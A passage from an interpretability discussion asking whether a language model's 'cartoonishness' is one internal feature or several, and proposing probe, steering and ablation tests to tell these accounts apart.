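A labelling model given only the top examples might label the three latents on the curve "exaggeration", "slapstick" and "cartoons". The third would look like the cartoon feature and have high precision, but it would miss everything mildly cartoonish. Raising latent B further would not turn slapstick into a cartoon.

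A linear probe could not settle which of these accounts is right. If the five versions lay along a quarter circle, from 0 to 90 degrees, the sine of their angles would rise steadily from 0 to 1, so a probe along that axis would order them correctly even though the representation curved through two dimensions. Researchers would also have to check whether the intermediate versions lie on the straight line between the extremes, and how moving the activation along the line or the curve changes what the model writes.

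The concept might instead consist of several separate features. Impossible physics, exaggerated emotion and spelled-out sound effects often occur together in cartoons, but a story can have any one of them alone. If the model represents them separately and they vary independently, they would be several ordinary features under the definition Engels and colleagues used, and "cartoonishness" would be our name for the combination.

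Smith's argument also allows for a model that writes cartoonishly because of how it continues each sentence, without internally measuring how cartoonish the story is. Steering could still work, because a difference of means between cartoonish and sober stories would pick up the habits of physics, emotion and sound effects together, and adding it to the activation would increase all of them. To distinguish this case from a unified feature, researchers could remove candidate units one at a time while the model continued a cartoon story. If one unit controlled all these habits, including in stories unlike those used to find it, that would be good evidence for an explicit representation. If each removal affected only one habit, and some habits survived every removal, the model could be reliably cartoonish without a cartoonishness feature.
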